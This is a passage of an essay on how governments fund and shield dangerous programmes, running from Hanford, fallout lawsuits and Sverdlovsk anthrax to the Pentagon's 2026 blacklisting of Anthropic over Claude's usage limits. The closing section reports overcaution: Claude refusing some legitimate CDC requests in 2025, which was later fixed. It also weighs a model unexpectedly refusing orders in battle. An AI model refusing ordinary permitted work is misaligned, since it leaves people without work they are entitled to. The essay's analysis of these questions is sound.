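Governments do sometimes cancel programmes. The Pentagon ended Future Combat Systems, a set of army vehicles and networks, in 2009 after spending $32 billion. More recently, the Army dropped its M-10 Booker armoured vehicle, and the Navy cut its Constellation frigates from 20 ships to two. In late 2025 the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling a control system for GPS satellites after 13 years and more than $7 billion. There is therefore a limit to what a government will spend on a failing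 programme, but it is high. Even after a cancellation, the state may cover the contractor's loss, as Kornai described. GAO reports that the Navy planned to spend $2 billion on finding other work for the frigates' shipbuilder and on training and retaining its workers.

### A $10 billion project

A ministry can ignore accidents as well as cost overruns, and this is the larger problem because an overrun loses only money. In an invented example, a project costs $10 billion, earns $6 billion and carries $18 billion of expected accident harm. A company would abandon it because it would lose $4 billion. The company need not know or care about the accidents, so its decision is partly luck. If the project earned $12 billion instead, the company would go ahead and make $2 billion, although the accidents would do nine times that much harm.

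A defence ministry might value a lead over a rival country at $20 billion. If it ignores the harm from accidents, it sees a gain of 6 + 20 − 10 = $16 billion. Society suffers that harm, so it loses $2 billion even if the lead is really worth $20 billion. If the rival builds the same thing, the lead disappears and society loses $22 billion.

The rival has a ministry too. Suppose that falling behind costs as much as a lead is worth, and that each project's accidents harm only the country that builds it. The outcomes for one country are then:

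| In billions of dollars | Neither builds | Only this country builds | Both build | Only the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry, ignoring accidents | 0 | +16 | −4 | −20 |
| Society, counting accidents | 0 | −2 | −22 | −20 |

The ministry will build whether or not it expects the rival to build. If the rival stays out, building scores +16 rather than 0, and if the rival builds, it scores −4 rather than −20. The rival's ministry reasons the same way, so both countries end up at −4 by their ministries' own figures, when both could have had 0 by staying out. The trap is much like the race between companies, except that no investor has to expect a profit.

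If the ministries count the accidents, the choice reverses, and each country does better to stay out whether or not its rival builds. With these numbers, the rivalry does damage only because the ministries leave out the harm. But if the lead were worth more than $22 billion, both countries would build even if their ministries counted every accident. An official could pass that threshold by raising the estimate from $20 billion to $25 billion, and would be hard to prove wrong because nobody buys or sells a lead over a rival.

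### Two supersonic airliners

In the 1960s three governments put public money into supersonic airliners. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde together. The following year President Kennedy committed the United States to building its own, partly to avoid leaving the market to Concorde. Boeing won the competition to design it, and the federal government paid most of the development costs.

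Congress stopped the American project in March 1971, when the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further money, days after the House of Representatives had done the same. Opponents objected to the cost, the sonic booms, the noise around airports and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. Boeing had not yet flown a prototype, so the project ended before sales could show whether it was profitable. But Boeing didn't continue at its own expense, which suggests that the project would have failed a market test years earlier.

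Concorde survived similar objections. A new British government wanted to withdraw in 1964, but the treaty with France did not allow either country to leave, and ministers feared that France would sue. The aircraft began carrying passengers in 1976. Only the two countries' national airlines bought it, and the governments never recovered their development spending.

Votes, rather than losses, can therefore cut off public money. The British and French governments learned from Concorde's sales that it was a commercial failure only after they had paid for it. Votes do have one advantage over sales, which is that Congress could weigh a harm that ticket prices would have left out. An airline's customers pay to arrive early and have little reason to care about a sonic boom over somebody else's house, but the people in the house can write to their senator.

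But politicians may also cancel the wrong programmes. Noll describes two American research programmes of the 1970s, on broadcast satellites and solar cells, that tried several technologies at once and did well at first. The government ended them prematurely when the new technologies began to create losers.

The supersonic airliners were also easy to debate in public. Anyone could hear a sonic boom, and neither country's safety depended on crossing the Atlantic in half the time. By contrast, members of Congress who vote against a missile have to answer the claim that a rival will get ahead, often without seeing the classified evidence.

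### What the market would leave out

A project can fail the profit test and still be valuable. If the hypothetical $10 billion project caused no accidents and the lead over the rival really was worth $20 billion, the project would be worth $16 billion to society. A company would still abandon it because the company couldn't charge citizens for their security.

Noll gives another reason why private firms would do too little military research. Once a firm has invented a weapon, a government that is the only buyer can force the price down to the cost of production, leaving nothing to pay for the research. Firms that foresee this won't start the research. Basic science has a similar problem, because a discovery is hard to keep secret and often impossible to patent. Noll reports that most studies find between 25% and 75% of the benefits of private research go to people other than the innovator.

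Military research has also given civilians valuable technology. The Pentagon developed GPS and paid for the early internet, and military money helped to produce jet engines and computers. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen provide the best evidence of a wider effect. In a study of industries in rich countries over 23 years, summarised in the LSE Business Review, they estimate that 10% more military research leads firms to spend about 4% more of their own money on research. In the American aerospace industry, $3.0 billion of military research in 2002 led companies to spend another $1.6 billion.

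The effect on productivity was much smaller. American military research grew by about half between 2001 and 2004, and the three economists estimate that the increase raised annual productivity growth by 0.006 percentage points, before counting the cost of the taxes. Bellais cites earlier work by Frank Lichtenberg that found essentially no effect. A gain that small would be easy to miss, so the two results are closer than they seem.

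It is harder to say whether civilian research would have achieved more with the same money. Smith observes that people cite the internet to justify military research but rarely cite the World Wide Web, which came from the physics laboratory CERN, to justify particle physics. Without a military threat, though, governments might not have spent the money on research at all. Noll found some support for this in American budgets. From the 1950s onwards, federal spending on civilian research generally rose and fell with spending on military research, sometimes a few years apart, with the Reagan years as the main exception. But the supply of scientists also limits research. When nearly all of them already have jobs, a new weapons laboratory has to hire them away from other work.

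Not having to make a profit could also make a programme safer. Its managers have no quarterly results to report and no customers to lose to a competitor, so they can spend two more years on tests. According to Smith, armed forces in peacetime tend to put quality first, cost second and speed last. British military purchases made by the normal route take about seven years on average.

However, a programme can be slow without being careful. GAO attributes the delays in American programmes to immature technology, faulty software and poor test results, among other causes. Some late programmes still rush their tests. By the end of 2021 the F-35 fighter was years behind schedule, yet Lockheed Martin had built 753 without completing the operational testing that usually comes before full production. Smith cites J. Ronald Fox, who studied five decades of attempts to reform American weapons buying.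 Fox thought managers had good reason to resist early testing, because it took time and money and a bad result could put the programme at risk.

Governments may also become unwilling to wait when a rival seems close. In wartime, Smith notes, speed becomes essential, and Britain's urgent purchases usually take less than six months. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, had no shareholders to satisfy and could have taken its time, but it finished in about three years because the people who started it feared that Germany would build one first.

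## Secrecy and legal immunity in state programmes

Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium for the Manhattan Project. Most of the people who worked there did not know what the plant was for until the government announced the bombing of Hiroshima, so they could not demand extra pay for the danger or refuse the work because of it. A tax-funded programme does not depend on customers or investors. Secrecy can also keep workers from quitting and neighbours from protesting, and the law can protect the programme from victims who find out and sue.

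### What the neighbours did not know

In December 1949 Hanford's operators deliberately released several thousand curies (a unit of radioactivity) of radioactive iodine into the air. The Air Force wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the gases they gave off. The iodine settles on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in children's thyroid glands. Because it decays within weeks, families downwind could have protected their children by giving up fresh milk for a while. The government did not tell them about the release until 1986.

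Hanford stopped making plutonium in the late 1980s, and its clean-up is one of the most expensive in the world. GAO's *Hanford Cleanup*, an audit from May 2026, describes about 55 million gallons of radioactive and hazardous waste in 177 underground tanks. The Department of Energy assumes that 12 of the 43 single-walled tanks in three groups GAO examined are leaking. The department estimated in 2025 that finishing the clean-up would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion and take until 2086. The lower figure averages about $6 billion a year. Exchange Monitor reports that the department had already spent $65 billion, and that its lower estimate had risen by $72 billion in three years.

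None of this cost was included in the price of a bomb. Private mines have also left taxpayers with poisoned land, usually because their owners went bankrupt. The federal government could always have afforded better storage, but no neighbour had both the information and the legal power to make it pay.

### When the government is the defendant

Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a state without its consent. The United States gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people sue over the negligence of federal employees much as they would sue a private employer. But Congress made an exception for "discretionary" functions, meaning decisions that call for a judgment about policy. The exception applies even if the official abuses that discretion.

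Between 1951 and 1962, the U.S. government exploded more than a hundred atomic bombs in the open air in Nevada. Nearly 1,200 people later sued over some 500 deaths and injuries that they blamed on the fallout. A trial judge heard 24 sample claims and upheld nine. He found, among other failings, that officials had chosen not to test milk for fear of alarming the public. In *Allen v. United States* (1987), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit reversed all nine decisions. The judges thought the government probably could have made better plans, but they held that planning was discretionary, so the government was immune even if the planners had been negligent. The plaintiffs had not shown that anybody at the test site broke a specific safety rule.

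The ruling gives an agency a reason to write vague rules. A family may have a case if the agency's manual requires staff to test the milk on every farm within a hundred miles and they skip the family's farm, but probably not if the manual only tells staff to protect the public as they see fit. Even when a claim succeeds, the money usually comes from a general Treasury fund, so the agency that caused the harm keeps its budget. Monroe McKay, one of the three judges, agreed that precedent required the result but called the act largely a false promise "in all but 'fender benders'". Congress began paying fixed sums to some of the people who had lived downwind in 1990, 28 years after the above-ground tests ended and too late to make them safer.

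Service members have even less protection. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that they cannot sue the government for injuries "incident to service", although the act's military exception covers only combat in wartime. Cameron Beck, an Air Force sergeant, was riding his motorcycle home for lunch in 2021 when a civilian government employee, distracted by her phone, turned her van in front of him and killed him. The driver pleaded guilty to a criminal charge, but the lower courts dismissed his widow's suit, and the Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in *Beck v. United States* (2025). Justice Sonia Sotomayor called *Feres* "difficult to justify" but thought that Congress, not the Court, should change it.

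The main argument for the rule is that judges should not second-guess military orders, since an officer who has to think about lawsuits may hesitate when he shouldn't. That worry is reasonable for a training exercise but has little to do with a woman on her phone. The government also pays disability and death benefits whether or not anyone was careless, so the payments don't reward a commander for taking more care. Unlike a civilian engineer, a soldier who thinks the work is too dangerous cannot resign.

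Congress has made some exceptions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Feres Doctrine*, a 2022 law lets veterans and others sue if they were exposed to contaminated water at Camp Lejeune, a Marine base, for at least 30 days between 1953 and 1987. Congress also allowed the armed forces to pay some medical malpractice claims. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *The Feres Doctrine* (2026), a brief from a group that wants the courts to abandon the rule, counts 597 such claims from 2020 to 2024, of which the services approved 20. Some of the others may have been weak, but the services were deciding claims against themselves.

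### When the defendant is a contractor

American courts have mostly refused to extend *Feres* to private companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* (2014). A soldier injured by a faulty weapon can therefore try to sue its manufacturer, but the manufacturer has its own defence.

David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia in 1983 and then drowned because he couldn't get out. His father argued that the manufacturer, Sikorsky, had designed the escape hatch badly, since it opened outwards and water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a contractor is not liable for the design of military equipment if:

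- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment matched them;
- the contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The justices added the duty to warn because a contractor would otherwise gain by keeping quiet, but the duty covers only dangers the contractor knows about. Suppose a $2 million test would reveal that a hatch jams underwater. An ordinary manufacturer that skipped the test would risk having to pay damages for any deaths. A military contractor that skipped it would be immune if the Navy had approved the drawings, while one that ran it would have to report the fault and might lose months on the contract. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that the approval might be no more than a rubber stamp.

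Antonin Scalia, who wrote the majority opinion, answered that contractors would add the cost of lawsuits to their prices, so the government would end up paying for its own design choices. He was probably right about the prices, but higher prices would also have been useful. If a helicopter with the bad hatch had cost $200,000 more than one with a good hatch, someone in the Navy might have questioned the design.

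In April 2026 the court limited the defence. Winston Hencely, a soldier injured by a suicide bomber at an American base in Afghanistan, had sued the contractor Fluor for failing to supervise the bomber, whom it employed. According to an August 2026 Congressional Research Service briefing, six of the nine justices let the suit go ahead because the government had not authorised what Fluor allegedly did. The ruling gives contractors a strong reason to follow the government's instructions, but not to check whether those instructions are safe.

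Even a contractor that loses in court may not have to pay. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the government promise to cover a contractor's losses when this would help national defence. A 1971 order by President Nixon allows such promises to exceed the money Congress has set aside, so legislators may never vote on the size of the risk. Unlike nuclear operators under the Price-Anderson Act, the contractor does not have to contribute to a shared fund for the largest accidents.

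Shortly before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Army hired Kellogg Brown & Root (KBR) to repair the country's oil industry and gave it one of these indemnities. People at a water treatment plant near Basra came into contact with sodium dichromate, a powder that can cause cancer. American and British soldiers who had guarded KBR's staff or the plant sued the company. An Oregon jury awarded some of them $85.2 million in 2012, but an appeal court threw out the judgment because Oregon's courts had no jurisdiction over what KBR did in Iraq. Before that ruling, KBR had claimed more than $30 million from the Army for its legal costs. In *Kellogg Brown & Root Services, Inc*, the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals found that the indemnity covered these costs, and Houston Press reported that the board had ordered the Army to pay.

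*Feres* barred the soldiers from suing the Army, yet the Army might have had to pay if they had won against KBR. The promise covered KBR's own negligence and would even have covered some claims arising from wilful misconduct, because the standard clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation excludes such misconduct only for claims by the government and damage to the contractor's property. KBR's contract also reimbursed its costs, so neither care nor carelessness would have cost the company much. Only the Army had money at stake, so safety depended on what the Army told KBR to do.

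In a report to Congress, LaPlante (2022), then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, counted 63 decisions on such requests between October 2018 and April 2022, 59 of them approvals. Officials sometimes impose conditions. Safety managers visit some contractors and recommend extra precautions before the government agrees, much as an insurer would. The Navy turned down two missile contractors because it saw no unusually hazardous risk. Congress has recognised that a contractor on a classified project may be unable to buy insurance because it is forbidden to tell an insurer what it is building, although none of the requests LaPlante counted gave that reason.

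| American rule | Effect on victims | Remaining legal reason to take care |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary-function exception | They cannot sue over an agency's policy choices | They may sue if staff break a specific rule |
| *Feres* | Soldiers cannot sue the government over injuries connected with service | Congress has allowed a few kinds of claim |
| *Boyle* | They cannot sue a contractor over a design the government approved | The contractor must follow the design and report known dangers |
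| Public Law 85-804 | They can sue, but the government may pay | Officials can demand precautions before they agree |

### The gap in Europe's AI law

The European Union's advance regulation of AI has a similar gap. Article 2(3) of the 2024 EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it covers private companies as well as ministries.

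For example, a company could sell an army a program that picks out suspected fighters from drone video, and the program would not have to meet the act's requirements for testing, record-keeping and human oversight. If a police force later used the program to look for burglars, the act would apply. The act also applies to systems with both military and civilian uses, so a developer cannot avoid it just by adding a military customer.

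The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so its legislators had limited room to regulate military AI. They also argued that international law was a better way to govern weapons. Excluding military AI from EU rules does not stop a member state from passing its own rules or a victim from suing under national law. But a state that writes safety rules for its own army can also waive them, and the people most likely to be harmed may live in another country and never learn that AI was involved.

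### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The treaty bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Within about two years the Soviet government had created Biopreparat, an organisation that made vaccines and medicines and used them as cover for weapons work. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head who emigrated to America in 1992, said it employed more than 30,000 people in the late 1980s.

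The armed forces also had their own laboratories. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from one into the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Alibek, who was not there, heard that a worker had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it. The authorities blamed infected meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid their notes and tissue samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

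The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson led a team that visited the city after the Soviet collapse. In 1994 they published a map showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Farm animals had died farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The team calculated that less than a gram of spores could have caused the outbreak.

A company that did this would have faced lawsuits, and its workers and neighbours would have wanted to know what else it kept there. The Soviet government moved production to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, where Biopreparat built a larger anthrax plant that Alibek managed for several years. He said the plant could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax within a year of an order to start. The families in Sverdlovsk got no official admission until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible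 and signed a law improving their pensions.

### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War. On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that it would give them up, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He did this without a treaty requiring it or an accident on the scale of Sverdlovsk forcing him to act.

In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army testing ground in Utah after a trial of nerve gas. Journalists investigated, Congressman Richard McCarthy pressed the Army for answers, and Congress restricted open-air tests. Nixon's government reviewed both chemical and biological weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep a biological arsenal, but the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, did not, and scientists including Meselson lobbied Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. They argued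 that germs act slowly and depend on the weather, that the United States could already respond to any attack with nuclear weapons, and that poorer countries might learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

Doubt about the military value of germ weapons explains why Nixon gave them up better than public anger does. Nerve gas, not germs, had killed the sheep, yet Nixon kept the nerve gas. He promised only not to use lethal chemical weapons first, because the military still thought it needed them to deter the Soviet Union. If public anger had decided the matter, he would more likely have given up the nerve gas. The anger probably did help to bring about the review.

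The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, so its officials could have argued that it did not need biological ones. But those best placed to make this argument had reasons not to. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biologist, urged the Soviet leadership to apply the new genetics to weapons, and his field received money and equipment as a result. Soviet newspapers could not report an incident like the one in Utah, and members of the Supreme Soviet could not demand figures from the generals. Many of those who worked on the weapons also believed that Nixon's announcement was a trick.

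The comparison suggests that a government will abandon a dangerous weapon if it comes to doubt the weapon's usefulness, and that it is more likely to hear such doubts if people outside the programme can investigate it. Two cases can't prove this, particularly when the countries differed in so many other ways. Nixon also gave up fairly little by his decision. He would have been much less likely to give up nuclear weapons, even if they too had killed sheep.

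### Auditors, inspectors and defectors

Government agencies do not always obey presidents. The CIA kept a small stock of shellfish toxin after Nixon had ordered its destruction, and a Senate committee exposed this in 1975. Legislators can also restore the right to sue or make officials disclose what they have promised. The Pentagon had classified KBR's indemnity, and after the Oregon verdict the Senate voted to make the Pentagon report such clauses to Congress, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Amendment to NDAA Forces Pentagon to Disclose Contractor Indemnification Agreements*.

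Auditors have less power, but they can raise the same issue for years. GAO had long reported that setting some of Hanford's less radioactive waste in a material like concrete would save billions of dollars compared with turning it into glass. In January 2025 the Department of Energy agreed to do this with part of the waste from 22 tanks. Washington State and the federal environmental agency also had to agree, and as regulators they could hold the department to deadlines, which GAO cannot do. Auditors, too, depend on records, and in March 2026 GAO found that the department's clean-up office struggled to keep complete ones, even though the office expected the remaining work at all its sites to cost more than half a trillion dollars.

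International inspectors can check a rival's programme as well as their own country's. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, they verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, including the American nerve gas that Nixon had kept. They are less effective when a government hides weapons, as Syria did after joining in 2013. Germ weapons are even easier to hide, because the same tank can grow a vaccine or anthrax. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that they would miss cheats and expose the secrets of honest laboratories.

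The Soviet programme began to unravel because Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described what it did. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the offensive work the following year, when Russia was also short of money. Russia has never let foreign inspectors into its main military laboratories, so outsiders can't be sure that all the offensive work stopped.

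Alibek was among the Soviet experts who made a return visit to America in December 1991. He had spent his career believing that the Americans were secretly doing the same work. They showed him disused buildings and laboratories that had moved on to other research, and he later said that the trip convinced him they had stopped in 1969.

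## The state as customer and part-owner of AI companies

States ran the germ-weapons laboratories of the Cold War, but they mostly buy frontier AI from companies, which have far more money to spend on it. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it for AI data centres. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon asked Congress for about $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems, less than a fiftieth as much. Both figures cover more than frontier models, since the companies' total includes ordinary cloud computing and most of the Pentagon's request was for drones and other unmanned vehicles. But according to thezvi, Anthropic alone had raised $141 billion before its share sale, about ten times the Pentagon's request.

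Buying access to an AI model is cheaper for a ministry than training one. If a model costs $10 billion to develop and commercial customers cover nearly all of that, a ministry can use it for perhaps $100 million, but would have to pay the full $10 billion to train its own. A ministry that trained its own would also have to work much faster than weapons programmes usually do to keep up with AI companies, which replace their models within months. The disadvantage of buying is that a company with other customers can refuse the ministry's terms.

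### How a buyer can penalise caution

Ordinary customers have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. A defence ministry may even refuse to buy a product because it has a safety limit.

Suppose a small company sells $100 million of image-recognition software a year, $60 million of it to the defence ministry, and spends $85 million. Its contracts forbid using the software to attack people unless a human makes the decision. If the ministry insists on removing that clause, the company can agree and keep its $15 million profit, or refuse, lose the ministry's business and run a loss of $45 million a year. The market then gives the company a financial reason to drop the clause, and the people whom the clause protected have no part in the sale.

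The ministry may have good reason to refuse a supplier's limit on how its AI is used, since a badly drawn limit could get soldiers killed. Nobody can tell from the lost sale whether the limit was wise. Competition doesn't help either if the ministry sets the same terms for every supplier. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" in all its AI contracts.

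### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

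Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its terms for the public. By January 2026 the military terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human control. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop it.

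In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. It is hard to believe both threats, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to buy and the second that the Pentagon needs it.

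Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". Other developers also began offering their models for defence and classified work, according to Mondaq.

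On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two different laws, relying on a memo in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here", but no agreement followed. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military went on using Claude during the war with Iran. In April Anthropic offered several agencies access to Mythos, a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software, and press reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

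### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected leaders and the officers under them answer for military decisions, while a company's executives do not. A commander also has to know that a model won't refuse an order during an operation. Michael told the court that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits, but that officials would have had to call the company in real time to get one. Having to make that call during a missile attack would be absurd, if he described the offer accurately.

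Models sometimes refuse legitimate requests. In 2025, Claude refused some from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though the agency was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which should reveal most such refusals, but testing might miss one that appears only in the confusion of a real battle.

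That same unreliability supports Anthropic's case. Testing that can't rule out an unexpected refusal also can't rule out an unexpected attack on the wrong people. Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet dependable enough for autonomous killing. It also argued that AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would protect Americans less than it seemed to.

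Amodei also offered repeatedly to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and a seller that the buyer can replace has little veto power. The Pentagon's complaint would be stronger if every leading developer insisted on the same limits, because a few unelected companies would then be making military policy. But according to Hegseth, the Pentagon had many other suppliers in February that had never raised these concerns.

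### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but found that it had breached the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government. Michael's memo said the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials had praised Claude during the two years the limits had been in place. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could secretly access a model the Pentagon was already using.

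Lin described the ban as an exercise of sovereign power rather than a customer's power over its own contracts. Unlike an ordinary customer, a government can forbid others to buy from a company as well as stop buying from it.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled that Anthropic had manipulated the product, within the meaning of the law, by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The judges did not dispute Lin's conclusions about the other law, which they thought did require a bad motive.

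They did disagree with her about why the Pentagon had acted. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, they attributed its action to the failed contract talks, because the Pentagon had dealt with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy without retaliating. They also allowed Hegseth to make a "clean break" rather than check each military use of Claude separately.

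| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can be a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the supplier might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
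| Is a bad motive needed? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Failure to agree on a contract |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "otherwise manipulate" should mean something hostile or deceptive, like the sabotage and malice mentioned just before it. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor for enforcing a lawful restriction the government disliked.

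Her warning is persuasive because anyone who designs a product has to decide what it will not do. The National Law Review points out that the ruling could cover a software company that sends updates or can cut off customers who don't pay. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics firm would count as a risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection. The majority answered the Pentagon's operational worry more convincingly than it explained where the government's power would stop.

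Under the two rulings, Anthropic remains barred from defence work but not from other government work. On 13 October, the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" against ordinary contractors (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

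On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits would be much wider than the two Lin described.

### Which companies can afford to refuse

The contract itself was a small loss for Anthropic. The company took in about $183 million a day at its third-quarter rate of sales, so the full $200 million was little more than one day's revenue. Government agencies provide less than 1% of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. That share might have been larger without the ban, but the Pentagon was never a dominant customer for Anthropic the way it is for a missile manufacturer.

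The designation threatened far more than the contract. In court, Anthropic said the full set of bans could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers asked it what the dispute meant for them. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's claim that the designation has already cost it billions, a figure no court has confirmed. The D.C. Circuit was sceptical about the harm to Anthropic's reputation because its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the ban, though a company can grow quickly and still lose billions it would otherwise have earned.

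With that growth, Anthropic could afford to be excluded from defence work, but it might not have survived the wider ban Hegseth originally announced, which barred Pentagon suppliers from all business with the company. Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic and also sell to the Pentagon. If they had obeyed the ban, Anthropic could have lost the computers it needs to run Claude. Judge Lin suspended the ban on 26 March, and the government later conceded that Hegseth had no authority to impose it.

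A smaller supplier might run out of money before it won in court. If the image-recognition company refused the ministry's terms and had $30 million in the bank, losses of $45 million a year would bankrupt it in eight months. Anthropic sued on 9 March and waited more than five months for Lin's final judgment, and in November it was still fighting the other designation. In April, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend that designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges as weighing wartime needs against "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", which for the smaller company would mean bankruptcy.

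Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Many of those companies will probably avoid a dispute like Anthropic's by never proposing a limit. There would then be no court record, so the effect on safety would be hard to measure.

### What a public stake would change

A government can also own part of a company. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, mostly by converting promised subsidies into shares. OpenAI has reportedly offered the government 5% of itself, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public stake of 50% in AI companies. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI hopes for, a 5% stake in it would be worth $70 billion and a 50% stake $700 billion.

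Critics worry that a government that profits from a company will regulate it lightly. Suppose that a safety rule costs a developer $10 billion a year in profit and prevents $15 billion of expected harm to the public. Even if the government owns no shares, it loses $2.1 billion in revenue if it taxes profits at 21%. If it is a shareholder, it also loses its part of the remaining $7.9 billion.

| Public stake | Government's yearly loss from the rule | Share of the harm an official must count for the rule to seem worthwhile |
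|---|---|---|
| None | $2.10bn | 14% |
| 5% | $2.50bn | 17% |
| 10% | $2.89bn | 19% |
| 50% | $6.05bn | 40% |

An official who counted all the harm would approve the rule in every case, but one who counted only a quarter of it would approve the rule if the government held a 10% stake and reject it if the government held 50%. The corporate tax already gives the government a larger financial interest in OpenAI than the company's offer would add.

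A small stake might still matter more politically than this calculation implies. Few voters notice lost tax revenue, but if a strict rule cut OpenAI's share price by a tenth, everyone could see that the public's $70 billion stake had fallen to $63 billion. A government that owned shares might also be tempted to rescue the company after an accident, which would soften the company's budget constraint.

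The effect on competitors depends on which companies the government has stakes in. If it had held a large stake in Anthropic in February, the blacklisting would have threatened its own investment, and officials might have hesitated. If its only stake had been in OpenAI, it would have profited from driving customers away from Anthropic. Equal stakes in all the leading developers would avoid that favouritism, but they would give the government a reason to protect the whole industry from strict rules.

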